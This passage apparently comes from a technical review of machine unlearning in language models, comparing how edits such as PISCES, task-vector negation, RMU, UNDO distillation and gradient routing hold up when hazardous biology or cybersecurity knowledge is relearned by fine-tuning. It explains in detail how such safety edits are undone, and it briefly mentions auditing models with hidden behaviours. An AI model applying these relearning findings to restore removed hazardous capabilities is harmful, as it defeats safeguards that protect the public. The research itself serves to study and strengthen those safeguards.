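On Llama, PISCES was clearly the most resistant to recovery, while models edited with the other four methods regained nearly all the targeted knowledge. On Gemma, PISCES did no better than MEMIT. But MEMIT's resistance there may come from general damage to the model, since it had cut accuracy on similar subjects to 38% of the original, compared with 84% for PISCES.

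After editing with PISCES, Gemma still regained 43% of its lost accuracy and Llama regained 63%. Without a reference model, it is unclear how much of this recovery indicates suppression. Editing where knowledge is stored seems to make relearning harder, but in these results it fell well short of erasing the knowledge.

How PISCES edits the vectors may explain part of the recovery. It doesn't change each unit's input weights, so the unit still fires when the concept comes up. It also pushes the feature past zero, so the unit now counteracts the concept. In this respect the edit resembles negation. The unit still distinguishes the concept from everything else, so fine-tuning only has to change the sign of its effect.

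The method also depends on finding good features. Concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, were easier to remove than uranium, for which the autoencoder had no clear feature. Across the concepts, accuracy after the edit tended to be lower when the features matched the concept better (correlation −0.72). Editing many features tended to lower general scores, probably because the autoencoder rebuilds each vector imperfectly and the errors add up.

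### Improving a model by deleting weights

The experiments so far edited a capable model and tested what remained. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead improved language models by setting a few of their weights to zero and changing nothing else. Their result suggests that a model may have much more ability than its score shows.

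The Deletion Tuning method gives a trainable score G to every weight w in the gate projection, a part of each MLP layer that helps set the coefficients of its hidden units. During training, the model uses w × σ(αG), where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. As α rises, the function becomes a sharp step, so each weight with a positive score ends up with its pretrained value and each weight with a negative score becomes zero.

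The table shows results for models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The Llama scores are for GSM8K, and the Qwen scores are averages over six maths tests. In every run for which Lu and colleagues list the number of deletions, the method set fewer than 0.05% of the model's weights to zero.

| Model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Deletion Tuning |
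|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1.2% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
| Llama 8B | 60.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 10.4% | 19.0% | 17.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 40.2% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen 30B | 49.4% | 58.4% | 58.5% |

Deletion Tuning fell short of full fine-tuning in the smallest models and matched it in the larger ones. Using a standard pruning score to pick unimportant weights and deleting them without training changed accuracy very little at best, so Deletion Tuning's gains came from learning which weights to delete.

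The pretrained models probably already had most of what they needed to solve these problems, but a few weights were interfering. All the value vectors kept their pretrained values, and only the coefficients that scale them changed. Hong and colleagues found the opposite effect, where edits hid knowledge by changing the coefficients. Llama 1B's jump from 1.2% may have an even simpler explanation, since a score that low suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in the required form.

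One objection to this reading is that choosing which weights to delete can itself add information, as choosing a mask for merged weights does. Another is that the list of deletions is large enough to hold plenty of new information. For Llama 8B, the compressed list takes up 8.4 MB, or about 70 million bits, though much of that is probably random noise from the scores' starting values.

Lu and colleagues raise the other objection themselves. They let the models try each problem 128 times. The original Llama 8B solved 95.3% of the problems at least once, and the trained version solved 99.6%. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 74.0% and 80.1%. So the trained models solved some problems that the originals failed on every attempt, which Lu and colleagues regard as a new capability.

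The apparent new skill could also be a rare ability that became more common. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has only a 12% chance of solving it at least once in 128. If its success rate rises to 5% per attempt, that chance becomes 99.9%. The results can't show whether the skill was absent before or present but very unreliable, and the truth may be a mixture of the two.

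Deletion Tuning gives an unusually clear example of how little a task vector may contain. Its task vector τ is −w at each deleted weight w and zero everywhere else. Subtracting τ from the trained Llama 8B restores the deleted weights and lowers the score from 83.6% to 60.3%, even though the weights that produced the higher score are still in the network. Negation subtracts τ from the original model instead, which would double each of those deleted weights at λ = 1. Doubling them might obstruct the capability further, but it would leave more than 99.9% of the network's weights unchanged.

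### Why finding a circuit is stronger evidence than not finding one

Finding one working route to an answer shows that an edited model still contains it, but proving that the answer was erased requires ruling out every possible route, including those nobody has thought of. That search is feasible in the small clause networks of Kodama and colleagues, but not in a language model with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

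A positive result is reliable only if the repair is too simple to supply the answers itself, as when it removes a single direction for all questions. If the repair copies signals or weights from the original model, the tester should apply the same repair to a model that never learned the material. If that model also gives the answers, they came from the repair.

Negative results can mislead in more ways than positive ones. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a fact usually depends on many neurons, and that the same neuron can serve quite different facts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so a search for neurons that respond only to hacking would miss it.

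A model can still give a plausible wrong answer after a successful deletion. 新智元 reports that when researchers disabled the neurons that helped a model name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. Part of the circuit was gone, but the rest still narrowed the answer down to a famous Latin American writer.

Searching gets harder as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Splitting signals into features with a sparse autoencoder may not shorten the search, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that circuits made of neurons are about as small as circuits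 made of features.

Shone and Dunlap's tests of their own tools give a rough idea of how often a search misses a behaviour that is present. They had an AI auditor examine 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours, three times each. According to 新智元, the auditor identified the behaviour in 40% of the audits when it could see only outputs. This rose to 61% when it could also push the model along the main directions of the fine-tuning change, and to 75% when it could read the neurons as well.

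A model can also regain a capability easily after the circuit behind it has been completely removed. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, deleted the neurons most closely tied to a concept and then retrained the models. Performance returned quickly, and the concept reappeared in other neurons, partly in earlier layers. A test that checked only the original location would have missed the recovery.

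## Models that resist relearning, and what the resistance costs

Language models resist relearning best when the weights that remain never held the capability. Developers can achieve this by filtering the training data, training a fresh network on an edited model's answers, or confining the capability to weights they later delete. These methods usually take far more compute than subtracting a task vector. Some edits to existing weights have also resisted relearning well, but others only seemed to because the edited model was too damaged to learn. None of these experiments tested task vector subtraction, so they provide a standard for judging it but only indirect evidence of whether it would meet that standard.

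### Models that never saw the material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. Their filter searches each document for listed terms and passes any document with at least two of them to a small classifier. A stricter version discards every document with at least two listed terms, about 8% of the pretraining text. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that training did. But the text has to be filtered before training, so a finished model would have to be pretrained again.

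O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier models edited after pretraining. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, an edit that scrambles a model's internal representations of the forget set.

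Even so, the run took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and a determined person could train for longer. The filtered models could also answer biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

The study also gives a reason to distrust 25% as the guessing level on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A model that picks up this habit during fine-tuning would seem to have recovered nearly half of the answers without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives.

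Filtering training data seems to work less well for behaviour than for facts. Another group trained models on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. This complicates any relearning test of the less toxic GPT-2 that Ilharco and colleagues made by subtraction, because a reference model that had never read toxic comments might pick up toxicity just as fast.

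### Copying an edited model's answers into a fresh network

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to test whether a model that answers exactly like a retrained reference also relearns like one.

Lee and colleagues trained a network with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference network of the same design on the English alone. They then trained two students to match the reference's outputs in both languages, one starting from the bilingual network's weights and the other from random weights. Both students matched the reference almost perfectly. But when they were trained on Korean for 500 steps, the student that started from the bilingual network relearned it quickly, while the one that started from random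 weights learned it about as slowly as the reference. The researchers got the same result with arithmetic, where the skills to be forgotten were multiplication and division.

The two students gave nearly identical answers before relearning, so no test of outputs could have distinguished them. They differed only in their starting weights, which is a serious problem for negation because it also starts from the capable model's weights.

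A perfect reference is rarely available, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with edited models as teachers. They edited these models with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all possible answers on the forget set. The fresh students relearned more slowly than their teachers in every case, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic. The RMU teacher scored only 62% on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the forgotten problems right, while the MaxEnt teacher scored 80% and 1.3%.

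Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the edited model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_edited + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the edited model to overwrite, and β sets the strength of the noise. The edited model is then the teacher. Larger values of α made the student more resistant but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation.

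When β = 0, UNDO shrinks every weight before the repair. Subtracting 4τ from the two-weight network was equivalent to this with α = 0.8, but subtracting a real task vector doesn't shrink a whole network like this.

UNDO was less convincing on a larger model. Lee and colleagues used it with α = 0.25 to try to remove the WMDP material from Gemma 2 2B. Relearning slowed down, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining, so more training might have reduced the damage.

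### Confining a capability to weights that can be deleted

In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues controlled which weights each piece of training data could change, so that one part of the network learned the unwanted material. They then deleted that part. In a transformer with 28 million weights, the resulting model was less resistant to retraining on 64 forgotten examples than a model trained on filtered data. After a correction for general damage, it was only about as resistant as a model treated with RMU.

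In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. Biology articles update only a reserved set of attention heads and MLP units. Articles that are clearly about something else pass through the network with those heads and units switched off, so the other weights learn to work without them. Unlabelled articles train the whole network as usual. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

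To measure resistance, Shilov and colleagues counted how many tokens of biology text each model needed to match an ordinary model's loss on biology. A model edited with RMU needed 13 million. Their model needed 92 million, as did a model whose training data left out all articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science. A model whose training data left out only the biology articles needed 85 million. Their method required about 6% more computation than normal training to reach the same general performance.

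Setting the reserved weights to zero is the same as subtracting a vector that equals those weights and is zero everywhere else. Subtracting a weight vector can therefore come close to erasing a capability if training has kept that capability out of the other weights. Subtracting an ordinary task vector may not come close, because the vector contains only the changes from a later fine-tune, and pretraining may have spread the capability across the network.

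Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to finished models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. REX copies the experts that respond most to hazardous text, then trains the model so that the copies handle that text and the original experts forget it. To produce the public version, REX removes the copies and applies a light round of RMU.

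After 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, the biology score of a REX model rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while that of a model edited with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But the comparison is biased towards REX, because its procedure puts the removable experts back for fine-tuning, then deletes them along with whatever they have learned. Someone who downloads the public version would fine-tune it without these experts, so the result doesn't show how quickly that version would relearn the hazardous material.

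*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the approach to larger models, one with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and one with 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning.

### Why fine-tuning undoes some changes first

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, suggest why most edits to existing weights are easy to reverse. They recorded a model's internal signals on the forget set and split them into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the signals vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for nearly all the variance. Gradient ascent mostly changed the signals along these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor components were smaller but lasted longer.

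Their theorem gives the fraction of a change that relearning reverses after T steps as

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along that component and c is a positive constant. The number of steps needed for a given recovery therefore grows as 1/σ². If relearning reverses 90% of the change along one component in 10 steps, a component with a hundredth of the variance takes 1,000 steps. After the first 10, only about 2% of the change along it has gone.

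The derivation assumes that the network stays in the linear regime described earlier and that the relearning data varies along the same dominant components as the forget set. It also assumes that a training step on one text shifts the signals on every other text in the same way. This last assumption can't hold for all text, because then no edit could affect one subject more than another, so at best it holds for texts on a single subject. The theorem plausibly explains the pattern, but it doesn't guarantee how any particular model will relearn.

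Xiao and colleagues turned the idea into a method, Minor Component Unlearning. It removes the average direction and the most dominant components from the model's signals before computing an edit's loss, so the edit has to act on the remaining components. They tried it with RMU and MLP Breaking, which trains the MLP layers to stop producing their original outputs on the forget set. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier method that removes dominant components from the weight updates.

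They used Deeb and Roger's relearning test, which measures accuracy on facts left out of the fine-tuning. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, originally scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 64.0% on the biology questions.

| Edit | Cybersecurity: after edit | After relearning | Biology: after edit | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
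| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking, minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

On its own, the new method reduced accuracy after relearning by less than four points. Most of the improvement came from CIR. CIR also steers edits away from dominant components, so the results support that idea better than they support the new method. Removing the same number of random or mid-ranked components gave less resistance, which suggests that the dominant ones matter.

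The best biology result is impressive for an edit to existing weights. Accuracy stayed near the guessing level after relearning, and general damage to the model can't explain this, because its MMLU score only fell from 65.1% to 64.5% after the edit. But the biology test had only about 29 held-out questions, so the last step of the improvement, from 29.7% to 26.4%, is a difference of about one question, though the gain also appeared in two other models. The fine-tuning data was also tiny compared with the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used.

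### Does a task vector act on the dominant directions?

The analysis covers gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking but not task vectors. It still applies to the simplest task vector, which comes from one epoch of full-batch training, because subtracting that vector is a step of gradient ascent. Subtracting it should therefore mostly change the dominant components.

A linear layer trained on squared error is a rough guide to longer fine-tunes. The fraction of the needed change it has learned along each input component after T steps is also 1 − exp(−cσ²T). A short fine-tune thus produces a vector that acts mainly on the dominant components, which relearning would also restore first. A longer fine-tune adds more along the minor components. Raising λ doesn't correct this imbalance, because it multiplies every part of the vector by the same amount.

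*Unmerge* may be particularly prone to this problem because it subtracts along only a few forget directions, which are likely to be dominant ones. Its penalty for disturbing the retain set would steer it away only from directions that the forget and retain sets share.

Researchers could check this without any training by running the forget set through a negated model and its original, then measuring how much of the difference in signals lies along each component. They could also remove the dominant directions from τ before subtracting it. The remaining vector would probably need a larger λ to lower the forget score, and it is an open question whether it could do so without harming other tasks.

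### Flat regions and damped gradients

Fan and colleagues (2025) used sharpness-aware minimisation to try to make edits last. At each step, this method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the training loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The aim is to end in a flat region, where small changes to the weights don't bring the capability back.

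The benefit was inconsistent in tests by Xiao and colleagues. When they added the technique to NPO, accuracy after relearning fell from 66.7% to 61.9% in biology but rose slightly in cybersecurity, from 57.1% to 57.7%. When they added it to MLP Breaking with CIR, the cybersecurity score was 28.5%, better than the 31.6% from their own method, but relearning became slightly easier in biology. Lee and colleagues found that models edited this way lost much of their resistance under stronger relearning of up to 500 steps. A flat region may protect a model only until fine-tuning moves it out.

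*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) finds hidden units whose inputs rise when the model trains on a forbidden subject, then pushes those inputs far below zero. The units barely respond to small changes in such low inputs, so little gradient passes through them and learning slows.

This could make a model resist relearning while much of the capability stays in its weights. The model would resemble the two-weight network at (0, 0), where a tiny shift in the weights was enough to restart learning. A tester who suspects this could reset the affected units before fine-tuning, or try methods that don't rely on gradients, such as rewording the prompts.

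### Resistance that was really damage

A model can also relearn slowly because the edit has ruined it. To find such cases, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared the average squared gradient before and after an edit. This measures how strongly a text would push on each weight during training. They computed it for the forget set, for related material the model should keep, and for general text. They classed an edit as globally destructive if this measure changed almost as much on general text as on the forget set, or more.

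They then fine-tuned 11 edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 documents from the forget set, five times over. The table shows accuracy for six of these versions. The original model scored 69.8% on the biology questions and 65.7% on general knowledge.

| Editing method | Biology: before relearning | After | General knowledge: before relearning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
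| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| LoKU+FILA | 23.4% | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.9% |

The models from the last three edits were close to guessing on every subject, before and after relearning, although these edits look the most successful if judged by biology scores alone. The edits that left general knowledge mostly intact barely slowed relearning. Five of the 11 edits lowered biology scores without destroying the model, and all five of those models regained at least 97% of the biology accuracy they had lost.

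Across the 11 models, a larger gradient change on the forget set was associated with more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65, p = 0.030). Without the three destructive edits, the ordinary correlation was 0.76 (p = 0.028) and the rank correlation was 0.68 (p = 0.062). But three of the remaining eight edits had changed almost nothing, so those models had no lost accuracy to regain. Among the other five, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.4, which means little with so few models. The gradient change shows whether an edit had an effect, but it doesn't predict whether that effect will last.

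Damage doesn't always prevent recovery either. Gradient ascent reduced another model, Zephyr-7B, to about 26% on general knowledge, yet the same fine-tuning restored 16.5 points of its forget-set accuracy. A collapsed model may have lost the capability, or it may need only a small repair for the capability to work again.

Several checks can separate resistance from damage. The most direct is to teach the edited model unrelated facts, such as invented ones, and compare its learning speed with the original model's. If it learns the new facts at a normal rate but relearns the forgotten ones slowly, damage is an unlikely explanation. Testers can also train a damaged model on general text to repair it before running the relearning test.

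Fine-tuning settings also matter, since a learning rate that suits the original model may be wrong for an edited one. Lee and colleagues therefore tried several learning rates and reported the one that restored the most capability. A fair comparison between two edits needs similar starting scores. Xiao and colleagues compared versions with nearly equal accuracy on the forget set, and their method still resisted relearning better.

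The usual 95% rule for negation can miss damage to subjects close to the forget set, so a relearning test should also report scores on related tasks.

### Negation followed by distillation

Distilling a negated model into a newly initialized network would probably erase more than negation alone. The student would learn only from the outputs of θ_0 − λτ and wouldn't copy its weights, so most of the erasure would come from starting with new weights. This is a prediction, because Lee and colleagues didn't use a negated model as a teacher.

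It also depends on how much information the teacher's answers contain. In the coloured-digit experiment by Li and colleagues, the edited model was right only 5.0% of the time, so its answers still separated odd digits from even ones. A student that copied them would learn the same distinction, and the capability would pass into the new network. The teacher's answers on the forget set should therefore be uninformative, as MaxEnt's were designed to be. For negation, that means choosing the λ that brings the forget-set score closest to chance instead of subtracting as much as the retain set allows.

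Repairing a negated model by fine-tuning it on the retain set would take less compute, but it could restore the capability that negation was meant to remove, as it did with several of the edits that Siddiqui and colleagues tested. Their more resistant methods also moved the weights far from the original during the repair, and UNDO overwrites part of the network before repairing it.

Researchers could test whether the subtraction itself adds anything by training two students from the same negated teacher. One would start from a shrunken, noisy copy of θ_0 and the other from an equally shrunken, noisy copy of θ_0 − λτ. If both relearned the task at the same speed, subtraction would have helped only by changing the teacher's answers. Even if combining subtraction with distillation worked, it could take most of the compute that retraining takes, so it would mainly suit developers who already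 plan to distil a model to make it cheaper to run.
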